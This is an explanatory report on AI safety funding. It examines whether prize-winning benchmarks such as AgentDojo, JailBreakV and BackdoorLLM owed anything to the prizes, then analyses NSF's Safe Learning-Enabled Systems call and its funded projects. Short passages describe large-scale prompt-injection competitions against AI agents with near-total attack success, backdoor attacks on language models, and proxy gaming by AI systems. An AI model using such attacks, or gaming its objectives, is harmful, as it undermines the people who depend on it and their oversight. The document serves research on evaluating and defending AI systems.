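Long-tail robustness again got no money, although the SafeBench call had included "highly unusual situations". The robustness money went to the kinds of work that the 2021 paper had called for more of. Both benchmarks test large models, mostly against attacks that use visible text.

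### Would the benchmarks have existed anyway?

JailBreakV's paper appeared in April 2024, AgentDojo's in June and BackdoorLLM's in August, all after the Center for AI Safety's cut-off of 25 March.

Work on JailBreakV began before the SafeBench call came out. The paper defines forbidden content using OpenAI's usage policies, which its reference list records as accessed on 12 January 2024. The list gives 24 March, the day before SafeBench opened, as the access date for the image generator used for its pictures. The prize may have rewarded good timing as much as anything else, because the paper would have been ineligible if it had appeared a month earlier.

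AgentDojo's timing is less conclusive, since a team could perhaps have built it in under three months. But Debenedetti and colleagues write that no institution explicitly funded the benchmark, though two of them had fellowships or grants from Swiss public bodies. They evidently built it without a promise of prize money. The four categories don't seem to have inspired the project either. The paper presents AgentDojo as a test of adversarial robustness, but its 74 references don't include "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety".

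Before the award, the US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used Cybench to evaluate advanced models, according to the Center for AI Safety. AgentDojo had been through peer review and appeared at NeurIPS 2024. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with ETH Zurich, wrote in *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) that the benchmark had attracted a lot of interest since then.

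BackdoorLLM is the best sign that a prize might have led to more work. The winning entry's title mentions only attacks. A later version of the paper, which mentions the award in a footnote, adds "and Defenses" to the title and includes a toolkit of seven defences. Li and colleagues may have planned to add defences all along, but it's at least plausible that $50,000 and some publicity encouraged them. CAIS had also written, in its description of the winner, that it hoped the benchmark would help people develop better defences.

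A prize could also work by bringing a benchmark to the attention of other researchers. AgentDojo was still in use a year later, when *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 language models from six providers. The paper found substantial variation in their behaviour, which is evidence that AgentDojo wasn't saturated in May 2026, at least in the sense of every model getting much the same score. But researchers might have chosen it because of the NeurIPS paper, the cheap and simple software or the growing use of agents, so its continued use is only weak evidence that the prize brought it to their attention.

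A good AgentDojo score also doesn't prove that an agent is secure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long public competition in which people made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against agents built on 22 advanced models. More than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers turned these into a benchmark on which attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against every agent they tested. People who can keep changing their approach are a much harder test than the single generic attack used for AgentDojo's first results.

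Public institutions have also used this method. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes how CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, worked with the security company Gray Swan on a contest in which participants developed new attacks on AI agents.

The capability benchmarks may stop being useful sooner because they are small. Cybench and CVE-Bench have 40 tasks each, far fewer than Hendrycks had recommended, so solving one more task raises a model's score by 2.5 percentage points. Once a model solves all 40, evaluators need harder tasks to find out how much more it can do.

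## What did the National Science Foundation's call ask for, and what did it exclude?

On 27 February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, published a solicitation, or call for proposals, for research on AI safety. The solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million, 80 times what SafeBench awarded. A single sentence in it excluded research on adversaries, which had made up most of the robustness work at the NeurIPS workshop.

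A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a car whose software has learned to recognise road signs. The programme is usually called SLES.

### The money and the partners

NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of the 2023 and 2024 financial years, with proposals due on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. It expected to make about nine awards a year, in two sizes:

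| Project type | Budget | Longest duration | Awards per deadline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Foundation | Up to $800,000 | Three years | Up to 5 |
| Synergy | $800,001 to $1.5 million | Four years | Up to 4 |

Five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects at the maximum budgets would cost $10 million. A grant of either size can pay several doctoral students for years of new work, whereas SafeBench's prizes mostly rewarded benchmarks that teams had already built. SLES was therefore more likely than the prizes to produce research that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

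Only US universities and non-profit organisations could apply. Nobody could take part in more than one proposal per deadline or hold a senior role on more than two awards, which kept a few well-known laboratories from taking most of the money.

NSF's two private partners were Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker with a long-standing interest in risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of the grants it recommends. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. That is a quarter of the planned total, so NSF would have supplied the other $15 million if there was no further private contribution.

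NSF ran the peer review and made the funding decisions, while its partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, would "only observe". The partners could see anonymous reviews, summaries of the panels' discussions and, later, progress reports. Their employees couldn't take part in any proposal. If the partners influenced which research got funded, they probably did so before February 2023, while the terms were still being decided.

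### Phrases from the 2021 paper

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their abstract by describing machine learning systems as "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities" and increasingly used in "high-stakes settings". NSF's call begins by describing AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings". The call uses three matching phrases in the same order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

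The next sentence of the call covers the paper's first two categories, robustness and monitoring, also in order. NSF writes that safety requires systems that are "robust to extreme events" and are monitored for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". The paper had summed up robustness as enduring "extreme, unusual, or adversarial events", but NSF kept only "extreme".

There are more parallels further down:

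| Subject | 2021 paper | NSF's call |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | "trained and tested pointwise using specific cases" | "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set" |
| Surprises | "unknown unknowns" | "unknown unknowns" |
| Data for rare events | "artificial simulated data" | "systematically generated data" |
| Misplaced confidence | Calibration on data "unlike the training data" | "unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution" |
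| Hidden behaviour | "discover unexpected model functionality" | "identify unexpected behavior" |
| Skilful mistakes | "competent errors" | "competently achieving unintended objectives" |

Some of these are weak evidence. "Unknown unknowns" is a common expression, and anyone who works on calibration worries about unfamiliar data. But "pointwise" is a less common word for testing a model on one example at a time, and "competently" is an even less common way to describe a mistake.

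The SLES call differs from CAIS's benchmark prizes in its criticism of fixed test sets. An SLES team could have used a fixed test set, as JailBreakV does, but according to the call, a good score on one provides "only limited assurance" about what a system will do in unprecedented conditions.

Alignment is harder to find in the call's description of the programme, which doesn't use the word or mention human values. The closest phrase is "competently achieving unintended objectives", which would cover the boat that scored points by going the wrong way. But Hendrycks and colleagues discuss competent errors under long-tail robustness. They also cite one of the same sources in their alignment section, where they warn that a system may end up pursuing a goal its designers didn't write down. By their classification, then, the phrase belongs to robustness and has at most a slight connection to alignment.

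The call doesn't include systemic safety. It doesn't ask for research on using machine learning to patch insecure software or to help officials forecast a crisis, the paper's two main examples. NSF listed finance, medicine and criminal justice as areas where learning-enabled systems operate, and accepted "reliability under human error" as a notion of safety, but both concern whether the system itself is safe. A team could have proposed to make a forecasting model more reliable, but it would have had to justify the project by the model's safety rather than by the decisions it improved.

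### "Not in scope"

NSF ruled out four kinds of proposal:

- applications of existing machine learning methods that ignored safety characteristics such as robustness and uncertainty
- work on learning-enabled systems that didn't also focus on their safety
- work that improved safety mainly by improving ordinary performance
- "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries"

The first three rules were meant to keep out research that wasn't really about safety. The fourth excluded a large body of research that Hendrycks and colleagues had counted as half of their first category.

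The table applies the call to the paper's research problems. NSF didn't go through them one by one, so the last column is an interpretation of the call's wording.

| Research problem | Category in the 2021 paper | Position under the call |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and extreme events | Robustness | In scope, as "tail-risks" |
| Unfamiliar settings | Robustness | In scope, as "unseen domains" |
| Pixel changes, visible patches, evasion of malware detectors | Robustness | Out of scope |
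| Anomaly detection | Monitoring | In scope |
| Calibration | Monitoring | In scope, as "reliability amid uncertainty" |
| Trojans | Monitoring | Doubtful |
| Proxy gaming | Alignment | Doubtful |
| Cyberdefence and forecasting | Systemic safety | Not mentioned |

Researchers could propose to study how a self-driving car handles a hailstorm on a road with broken traffic lights, but not how it handles a doctored stop sign. Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind the programme, gave Federal News Network an example of how a system can fail people who are poorly represented in its training data, even when nobody intends harm. He said a face-recognition system trained on 120 faces with an even spread of skin tones will do much better than one trained on those faces plus 10,000 white faces.

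It is unclear whether the call covered Trojan detection, because two parts of it conflict. NSF wanted methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, which describes Trojan detection fairly well. But an attacker has to plant a Trojan, so detecting one also means securing a system against an adversary, which the call excluded. An applicant could have avoided the conflict by studying hidden behaviour that arises by accident in training.

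In proxy gaming, one AI system exploits another's errors without any person attacking either system. This problem was Hendrycks's main reason for caring about adversarial robustness. Because NSF didn't define "adversaries", research on it might have fallen outside the exclusion, although a reviewer who saw the words "adversarial training" could easily have decided otherwise.

The exclusion would have ruled out most of the robustness papers at the NeurIPS workshop, as well as AgentDojo and JailBreakV. Long-tail robustness was the only half of the category that researchers could openly propose to study in SLES, and work on it won no prizes in the CAIS contests or SafeBench.

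### Why leave out adversaries?

The solicitation doesn't give a reason for the rule. NSF (2023) held a webinar on 5 April to answer researchers' questions, and its staff may have explained the rule there. The explanations below are conjecture, though good evidence supports the first.

NSF already had a much larger programme that covered attacks on machine learning. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (2021), the call for its main security programme, lists "adversarial ML threats in model training, deployment, and reuse" among its topics, which covers poisoned data and Trojans as well as attacks on a finished model. The programme planned to spend $69 million a year on about 90 awards, and researchers could apply at any time. NSF didn't replace this version of the call until after it had published the SLES solicitation, so researchers could send proposals on adversarial robustness to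 SaTC instead.

NSF also planned to spend more on the subject. In its *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* budget request for 2023, it named adversarial machine learning among the increasingly sophisticated attacks it wanted researchers to defend against. It requested $159 million for the whole area, nearly half of it for education.

These figures don't show how much went to adversarial machine learning, because SaTC also covers cryptography, passwords, privacy, hardware and misinformation. But SaTC made at least one large award, the $10 million over five years that NSF announced in 2018 for the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. That is half the whole SLES budget. *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022) describes machine learning as vulnerable throughout its lifecycle and lists Jacob Steinhardt among the investigators. Steinhardt also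 co-wrote the 2021 paper, so at least one of its four authors knew from experience that NSF's security programme paid for such work.

NSF also funded research on almost the same systems as those in the SLES call, but under attack. Its CAREER program for early-career academics supported *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The project description says that systems which learn under safety constraints "remain vulnerable to attacks during operation or training", and proposes tests in a driving simulator and on real cars.

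Another possible reason is that engineers have traditionally separated safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns attackers. Different people often do the two jobs and publish in different places. Littman told Federal News Network that SLES would apply to software the kind of safety principles engineers use for bridges and aeroplanes. Bridge engineers plan for wind, overloading and metal fatigue, and usually leave protection against sabotage to others.

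A third explanation is that the partners, like Hendrycks, considered adversarial robustness too crowded. This fits the call's wording less well. A funder worried about crowding could have excluded only research on small pixel changes, as the AROW workshop's prizes did. NSF excluded both popular and neglected kinds of adversarial research, which looks more like an attempt to keep two programmes from overlapping.

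### What a proposal had to contain

Applicants had 15 pages to describe a project. They had to include separate sections headed "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation", and NSF would return a proposal without review if any of them was missing. Reviewers used the same four headings as criteria, in addition to NSF's usual criteria of intellectual merit and benefit to society.

A team that wanted to study the car in the hailstorm would use "Components" to describe the parts of the car's software that learn, such as the vision network, and to explain why a learned component is appropriate there.

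Under "Rationale", the team would explain in plain language what it meant for the car to be safe and why that mattered. NSF wanted an end-to-end property, one that applies to the whole system rather than a single part. The team could start with "The car never enters a junction with broken lights until it has stopped and the way is clear", but not with "The vision network recognises 95% of traffic lights", which describes only one part.

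The "Safety Plan" would list the environmental assumptions, the conditions under which the team claims the property holds. For instance, the team might assume that hailstones stay below a certain size, at least one camera keeps working and other drivers can brake within two seconds. The plan would also need a method, at least partly automated, for checking how far the property holds, perhaps a program that searches simulated storms for crashes.

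Under "Validation", the team would say how it planned to test that method. NSF accepted simulations, prototypes and scaled-down systems, so a model car on an indoor track might have been enough for a Foundation project. A Synergy project had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

The call allowed either a mathematical or an empirical notion of safety. If $E$ is the set of environments that meet the assumptions and $\varphi$ is the safety property, the strongest mathematical claim about a system $f$ is

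$\forall e \in E: \; f \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ in } e$

NSF conceded that proving this for every possible input might be impossible. A weaker claim is statistical. If $D$ is a distribution of environments, the team would show that

$P_{e \sim D}\big(f \text{ violates } \varphi \text{ in } e\big) \le \alpha$

for some small $\alpha$. If a simulated car completes $n$ independent drives without a violation, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly $3/n$. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean drives. The result holds only for storms like those in the simulator, which is why the environmental assumptions matter so much and why NSF wanted the simulated conditions to be "appropriately pessimistic".

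This gives a technical reason for treating attackers separately. Someone who sticks a patch on a stop sign isn't drawing at random from $D$, so 30,000 clean drives are almost no evidence of whether the attack will work. But the strongest claim, a proof that no pixel change up to a certain size can alter the network's answer, applies equally whether a vandal or dirt on the lens caused the change. The same theorem could therefore have been in scope if the applicant described it as research on noisy sensors and out of scope if they described it as research on attacks.

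The requirements favoured people who already stated the conditions under which their systems should work. Researchers in formal methods prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification, and they routinely state what they assume about its surroundings. Control engineers design the software that keeps an aircraft level or a robot arm steady, and they usually set explicit limits on the disturbances it must withstand. NSF's examples of suitable techniques included program analysis, semantics, synthesis and verification, all familiar terms in formal methods.

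Researchers who studied language models had a harder time. It's fairly easy to specify that two cars must stay a certain distance apart, but nobody has a precise definition of a harmless answer from a chatbot. NSF did leave room for these researchers by accepting empirical evidence, naming interpretability as something that safety may require, and including general-purpose learned systems that others might later apply in many fields. But someone who could explain part of a model's reasoning would still have needed a statement of end-to-end safety and a plan for measuring it, and many would have needed a partner from another field to write these. NSF partly intended this, since it said it wanted to create a community of people who design learning systems and people who reason rigorously about them.

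In their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues ask for proofs most clearly when they call for certificates of adversarial robustness. NSF adopted their demand for rigour but excluded adversarial robustness from its call.

### Safety as a by-product

The rule about ordinary performance is closer to Hendrycks's own concerns. NSF refused proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", and gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example. A team couldn't win a grant for a more accurate vision model on the grounds that better vision prevents crashes.

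Hendrycks told other safety researchers that this rule put work with large capabilities externalities out of scope, which is a generous reading. The rule concerns how a project makes a system safer, not whether it also makes models more capable. Under it, NSF could have funded a team that invented a way to simulate rare road conditions and tested it entirely by its effect on safety, even if a developer could then use the same method to improve general accuracy.

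The rule also created a problem for long-tail researchers. *Safetywashing* later showed, using ImageNet-A, that scores on difficult photographs can rise almost in step with ordinary accuracy, so a proposal that measured success by such scores might have looked like ordinary computer vision. Scores on jailbreak tests tracked capabilities much less closely, but the rule about adversaries excluded those tests. Applicants who worked on unusual conditions therefore had another reason to offer guarantees or error bounds, because a gain in accuracy might not have counted.

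### Who wrote the call?

When the call came out, Hendrycks wrote that it followed a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential. He didn't say who had negotiated, drafted the text or asked for the exclusions. The talks would have begun in early 2022, a few months after the 2021 paper appeared, so everyone involved could have read it by then. The matching phrases make it very likely that whoever wrote the call's introduction used the paper or notes based on it. That person could have been Hendrycks, someone at Open Philanthropy or an NSF official.

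*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop, gives another account of the programme's origin, saying that the need for safe operation in control and robotics was "the catalyst" for SLES. In September 2022, during the year of negotiation, NSF sponsored a two-day meeting on safety and trust in AI. The organisers wanted to encourage collaboration between formal methods and machine learning, according to CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022), a page on a website for researchers who combine software with physical machines. There is no direct evidence that the meeting affected the call, but its subject is closer to the proposal requirements than anything in the 2021 paper is.

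The two accounts are compatible. Hendrycks and Open Philanthropy may have persuaded NSF to create an AI safety programme, and NSF's staff may then have written rules that suited the engineers they usually funded. This would explain why the borrowed phrases come mostly from the introduction, while the instructions to applicants have few parallels in the paper. Those instructions mattered more to applicants, because NSF could reject a proposal for lacking a safety plan but not for ignoring the four categories.

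Later plans for the programme also suggest that its scope was narrower than its introduction implied. The February 2025 workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* was also a meeting for SLES grant holders. *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the announcement from its hosts at the University of Pennsylvania's ASSET Center, said that participants would discuss AI safety as studied by machine learning researchers, in order "to broaden the scope of SLES".

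## What research did the National Science Foundation programme fund?

The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) funded eleven projects, none mainly about defending a system against attackers. NSF (2023) announced the awards, totalling $10.9 million, on 31 October 2023. In its call for proposals, NSF had planned for about nine awards and $10 million a year.

The announcement doesn't list individual budgets, but they can be partly worked out from the limits in the call. Foundation grants could be up to $800,000 and Synergy grants up to $1.5 million, so at least three of the eleven must have been Synergy projects. Eight Foundation grants and three Synergy grants at the maximum budgets would cost exactly $10.9 million.

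The second round is harder to reconstruct, but at least three awards appear to come from it. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reported in September 2024 that two professors at the University of Illinois had received $800,000 for work on language models. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue have SLES awards that began on 1 October 2024. If NSF kept to its two-year budget of $20 million, about $9 million remained for this round. The three awards total at most $3.8 million, so there were probably others.

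### Sorting the projects

The table lists each project under one category, based on the main thing its team planned to produce. The definitions of long-tail robustness, monitoring and alignment come from the 2021 paper.

Verification has its own group, which covers methods for showing, by proof or statistics, that a system meets a written safety requirement, and methods for training a system to meet one. Hendrycks and colleagues had listed certificates under robustness, but a team can also verify an alarm or a limit on what a chatbot may write.

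The classification relies on award abstracts where they give enough detail and otherwise on the short summaries in NSF's announcement. The last column gives the most plausible alternative classification.

| Universities | Planned work | Category | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | | | |
| Wisconsin | Detect data unlike the training data | Monitoring | Long-tail robustness |
| Princeton | Watch robots and intervene when necessary | Monitoring | Verification |
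| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Keep power systems safe in rare events | Long-tail robustness | None |
| Virginia | Find and fix rare failures in self-driving software | Long-tail robustness | None |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Help autonomous systems adapt to unknown obstacles | Long-tail robustness | Verification |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Manage risk in unknown environments | Long-tail robustness | Monitoring |
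| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Add safety guarantees to reinforcement learning | Verification | Long-tail robustness |
| Pennsylvania | Train robots to meet written specifications | Verification | Monitoring |
| Nebraska, Augusta | Assess whether autonomous systems are safe | Verification | None |
| UCLA, Illinois | Enforce constraints on AI-generated sequences | Verification | Alignment |
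| Harvard | Keep generative AI to its intended behaviour | Alignment | Verification |
| **Second round (known awards)** | | | |
| Georgia Tech | Combine control theory with machine learning | Long-tail robustness | Verification |
| Purdue | Test and repair self-driving software | Long-tail robustness | Verification |
| Illinois | Measure and reduce unsafe language-model output | Monitoring | Alignment |

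Of the eleven first-round projects, four (36%) are on long-tail robustness, four on verification, two on monitoring and one on alignment. None are on systemic safety, which the call didn't ask for.

Using the alternatives in the last column, there could be between two and six long-tail projects. If all the verification projects were counted as robustness, eight of the eleven projects (73%) would be in that category. Even two long-tail projects would be a change from the prizes, none of which went to work on long-tail robustness.

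Most SLES investigators come from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines run by software), according to *Science of Safe AI*, the 2025 workshop report. The call's requirements favoured people with these backgrounds.

Phrases from the 2021 paper reached some of these researchers through the call, as one abstract shows. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, the abstract for a Georgia Tech award, begins with systems "rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities". It also repeats the call's criticism of testing systems "pointwise" and refers four times to monitoring for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". These phrases are poor evidence that the project's leader, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, changed his research. He is an established specialist in control theory and reinforcement learning, and the proposed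 methods are control theory, formal methods and teams of autonomous agents.

### Rare events without an attacker

In a project called "CRASH - Challenging Reinforcement-learning based Adversarial scenarios for Safety Hardening", a University of Virginia team planned to look for rare, realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software so that the failure doesn't happen again. The adversary is a testing program rather than someone on the road trying to make the car crash, so the project seems to fall outside the call's exclusion despite the word "adversarial" in its title.

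A program like this can search for failures much faster than ordinary simulation can. Suppose a car fails in one of every million simulated drives. A team that samples drives at random will need about a million of them, on average, to see one failure. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, and here it could control the other traffic and score points for causing trouble. If $s$ is a scenario, $H(s)$ is the harm the car causes or suffers in it and $R(s)$ is how realistic it is, the search looks for

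$\max_s H(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(s) \ge r$

Without the limit $r$, the program could create impossible dangers, such as a lorry dropping from the sky. Participants in the 2025 workshop were similarly concerned that preparing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system too cautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for an impossible danger may be hit from behind.

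A team can't use failures found by deliberate search to estimate how often the car fails, because the program was searching for them. Random drives do give that estimate, so a team needs both methods if it wants to find failures and know how likely they are.

By funding CRASH, NSF showed that its exclusion didn't cover every use of adversarial methods. Applicants could search for the worst case as long as they were studying accidental dangers.

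The Purdue project, led by Tianyi Zhang, has a similar aim but involves studying the software's internal workings. A self-driving car has separate modules for tasks such as recognising objects and planning a route, and the fault behind a near-collision may start in one module and become visible only in another. According to the award listing on CPS-VO, the project covers testing, debugging and repairing the software for near-collision traffic, including scenarios the car hasn't met before.

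The project by Illinois and South Carolina shows why long-tail robustness and verification are hard to separate. Its title promises "guaranteed tubes". In control theory, a tube is a region around a planned path that the machine must stay inside. If $x(t)$ is the machine's state at time $t$ and $x^*(t)$ is the planned state, a tube of radius $\rho$ means that

$\|x(t) - x^*(t)\| \le \rho \quad \text{for every } t$

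A drone with a guaranteed tube of half a metre can safely fly through a gap that leaves more than half a metre on each side of its path. The team's design, "Data-enabled Simplex", builds on the older Simplex design, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more advanced one is about to leave the safe region. The new version is meant to let the system learn and adapt to unexpected changes, so it counts as long-tail robustness here, but the tube itself is a verified property.

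The project by Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State could also fit either category. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average result of an action. Distributional reinforcement learning, the method named in the project's title, estimates the whole range of possible results and how likely each one is. This can reveal risks that an average hides. For example, two routes might each take a delivery robot ten minutes on average, but one might carry a 1% chance of a serious crash. NSF's summary stresses the lack of safety guarantees in reinforcement learning, so the table lists the project under verification.

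Nebraska and Augusta's project is a clearer case of verification. According to a copy of the award record on FindGrants, the researchers planned a formal language for stating how an uncertain system should behave over time. They would use it to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a car avoids every collision, and numerical ones, such as how likely a collision is. They planned to run tests in a simulator and on F1Tenth cars, which are small-scale versions of autonomous vehicles. The abstract describes the goal as protection from "accidental failures".

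### Wisconsin and unfamiliar data

Hendrycks and colleagues put anomaly detection under monitoring, though researchers often describe detecting unfamiliar data as robustness. An anomaly detector doesn't make a vision model better at recognising an unfamiliar object.

Sharon Li, who leads the Wisconsin project, had been the invited speaker on distributional shift at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop. She and her colleague Jerry Zhu presented the project at the 2025 meeting. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) illustrated the problem with a scene from a video of a Tesla that nearly ran into a train. A model trained on driving data labelled an unknown object as a billboard with 95% confidence, and the slide showed the dangerous conclusion that it was safe to drive on.

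A typical detector gives each input $x$ a familiarity score $S(x)$ and accepts the input only if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. The model's own confidence, the obvious choice of score, fails in the billboard example because the car would have accepted the model's answer even with a threshold of 90%.

Li and Zhu planned to learn from "wild data", which a system meets after deployment. Such data are plentiful, but nobody has marked which examples are familiar and which are not. A little arithmetic shows how a detector can learn from them anyway. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the wild data is unfamiliar, and the detector accepts a share $a$ of the familiar inputs and a share $b$ of the unfamiliar ones. It then accepts

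$(1-\pi)a + \pi b$

of the wild data altogether. Researchers can measure $a$ separately on their original training categories and hold it at, say, 95%. Any fall in the total must then come from a fall in $b$, the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through. If 10% of the wild data is unfamiliar and $b$ falls from 60% to 10%, the total falls from 91.5% to 86.5%. The researchers can see the improvement without labelling a single wild example.

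This works only if the familiar part of the wild data resembles the original data. If the detector was trained on sunny roads and the car now drives in fog, ordinary cars may look unfamiliar, and a lower total may mean that the detector is rejecting things it should accept. The wild data must also include the kinds of unfamiliar objects the detector needs to catch, since a detector that has seen trains may still miss a fallen tree.

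The project has three parts. The first uses wild data already collected, and the second uses data that keep arriving, so that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can change with the surroundings. The third extends the work to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Li and Zhu gave examples in which models that accept images struggled with unfamiliar inputs, including one about a digit in a picture.

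In all three parts of the project, Li and Zhu want safety to be an objective during training, rather than something engineers add afterwards. The project therefore does somewhat more than add a warning system to a finished model, which is the best argument for classifying it as robustness instead.

### A kitchen robot with written rules

The larger of the University of Pennsylvania's two first-round projects is "Specification-guided Perception-enabled Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning", or SpecsRL. Its four investigators planned to train a robot for jobs such as cooking pasta and setting a table, according to the ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*.

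Training a robot on a score alone risks the boat-race problem, so the team wanted people to write down the required sequence of steps and the things the robot must avoid. In temporal logic, a standard notation for rules about time, part of a pasta recipe might be

$\Box\,\neg\text{spill} \;\wedge\; \Diamond\big(\text{boil} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{add pasta}\big)$

The symbol $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "at some point from now on". The formula requires that the robot never spills, that the water boils at some point, and that the pasta goes in then or later.

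The formula is precise, but the robot still needs a way to recognise a spill. The first part of the project would connect the words to visual examples, such as boiling water or water that stays in the pot while someone pours it. The second would give the robot a measure of the uncertainty in what it sees.

"Conformal" in the title refers to a statistical method for measuring such uncertainty. Suppose the robot uses a camera to estimate how high the water has risen in a pot. The researchers carry out $n$ trial pours and record the largest error in each, $s_1, \dots, s_n$. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and let $q$ be the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. If the next pour is like the trials, then

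$P(s_{n+1} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha$

With 99 trials and $\alpha$ set at 10%, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If $q$ is 1.5 centimetres, the robot can stop pouring when the water appears to be 1.5 centimetres below the rim, and the chance of an overflow will be at most 10%. The method works even with an inaccurate camera, because larger errors give a larger $q$ and the robot fills the pot less.

A long recipe makes this much harder. If ten steps each fail up to 10% of the time, the combined failure rate could in the worst case be 100%, so the ten guarantees set no useful limit on how often dinner fails. The researchers could require each step to work 99% of the time, but then they would need at least 99 trials per step to set any limit.

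The condition that the next pour is like the trials is harder to meet. A robot that is still learning will start to pour differently, and another kitchen may have steel pots instead of glass ones. *Science of Safe AI* says more generally that probabilistic guarantees depend on assumptions about the inputs, are unreliable when those inputs change and can miss rare events.

The remaining parts of SpecsRL partly address this. The robot would check its work as it went, and the team would design stress tests to expose failures. They would then test the whole approach in simulation and in a mock kitchen. Dinesh Jayaraman, one of the investigators, said part of the difficulty was knowing where the robot would fail. The team began work in October 2023.

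### Projects on generative models

Harvard's project and the one by UCLA and Illinois were the only first-round awards with generative AI as their main subject. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, so a rule about the whole answer has to influence the model before the answer exists. If $C$ is the rule and $x_t$ is the next piece of text, the ideal adjustment is

$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, C) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \, P(C \mid x_{\le t})$

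The first factor on the right is how likely the model was to write that piece without the rule. The second is the chance that the finished answer will satisfy the rule if the model writes that piece. For a rule such as "never include a patient's name", a program can set the second factor to zero as soon as a name appears. For a rule against discrimination, somebody first has to define discrimination, and the program then has to predict whether a half-written answer will discriminate once it is finished.

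The UCLA and Illinois researchers proposed algorithms that assess a system's safety in various scenarios and assure its behaviour. According to NSF's summary, the work would also help prevent bias and align AI with human values. The table still lists the project under verification because the project's title refers to verifying and enforcing constraints that someone must already have chosen.

According to its summary, Harvard's project will provide theoretical assurances that generative AI won't stray from its intended behaviour, along with checks and fail-safes. No other first-round project comes as close to having alignment as its main goal, though a fail-safe could equally belong under monitoring. The project's title, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", is the only one of the eleven that refers to the long term.

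The second-round Illinois project gives more detail about its method. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang wanted to replace some human ratings of a model's answers with safety measures that a computer can calculate. Their measures use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. If $P$ and $Q$ are two distributions of answers and $d(x,y)$ is how much two answers differ in meaning, the transport cost is

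$W(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,[d(x,y)]$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all the ways of matching answers from $P$ with answers from $Q$.

For instance, a patient might ask in two different wordings whether two medicines are safe together. Asked four times in each wording, the model says yes every time to the first, but yes three times and no once to the second. If a pair of answers counts as 0 when they agree and 1 when they contradict each other, the best pairing leaves one contradiction in four pairs, for a score of 0.25. A perfectly consistent model would score 0.

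A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so Zhao and Zhang also planned to use documents retrieved from the internet to estimate whether an answer is trustworthy, although this depends on finding accurate documents. To reduce unsafe answers, they proposed retraining open models and repeatedly prompting models whose weights they can't change.

Adams lists the project's three goals as robust-confidence safety, self-consistency safety and alignment safety. The first covers unfamiliar inputs and rare events, so it combines monitoring with long-tail robustness. The third means meeting the user's objectives, especially by not giving false or misleading information. Hendrycks might have called part of that "business alignment", while the honesty part would have come under alignment on the ML Safety website. The table puts the whole project under monitoring because the project's measures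 are mainly for detecting unsafe output.

### Does this research bear on advanced AI?

Open Philanthropy classified its $5 million grant to the programme under potential risks from advanced AI. Someone who gave money for that reason might be disappointed by a list of projects on cars, robots and power systems, and might conclude that the programme mostly gave established reliability engineering a new label. Engineers were already trying to keep such machines within safe limits before large language models existed, and NSF's Michael Littman had compared SLES to bridge engineering.

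The objection is strongest for projects that need a precise description of a safe state. Nobody has such a description for harmless chatbot answers or for an AI system that might mislead its operators about its goals, and a proof about a drone wouldn't provide one. *Science of Safe AI* also concedes that formal verification has serious problems with scale and that strong bounds are hard to achieve for large language models.

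*Human–AI Safety* (2024) argues that AI researchers have models with a broad grasp of context but no mature way to analyse how a system and its user affect each other over time. Control engineers have such methods but often rely on crude models of human behaviour. The paper proposes combining AI models with control methods so that an AI system can anticipate and avoid harmful interactions.

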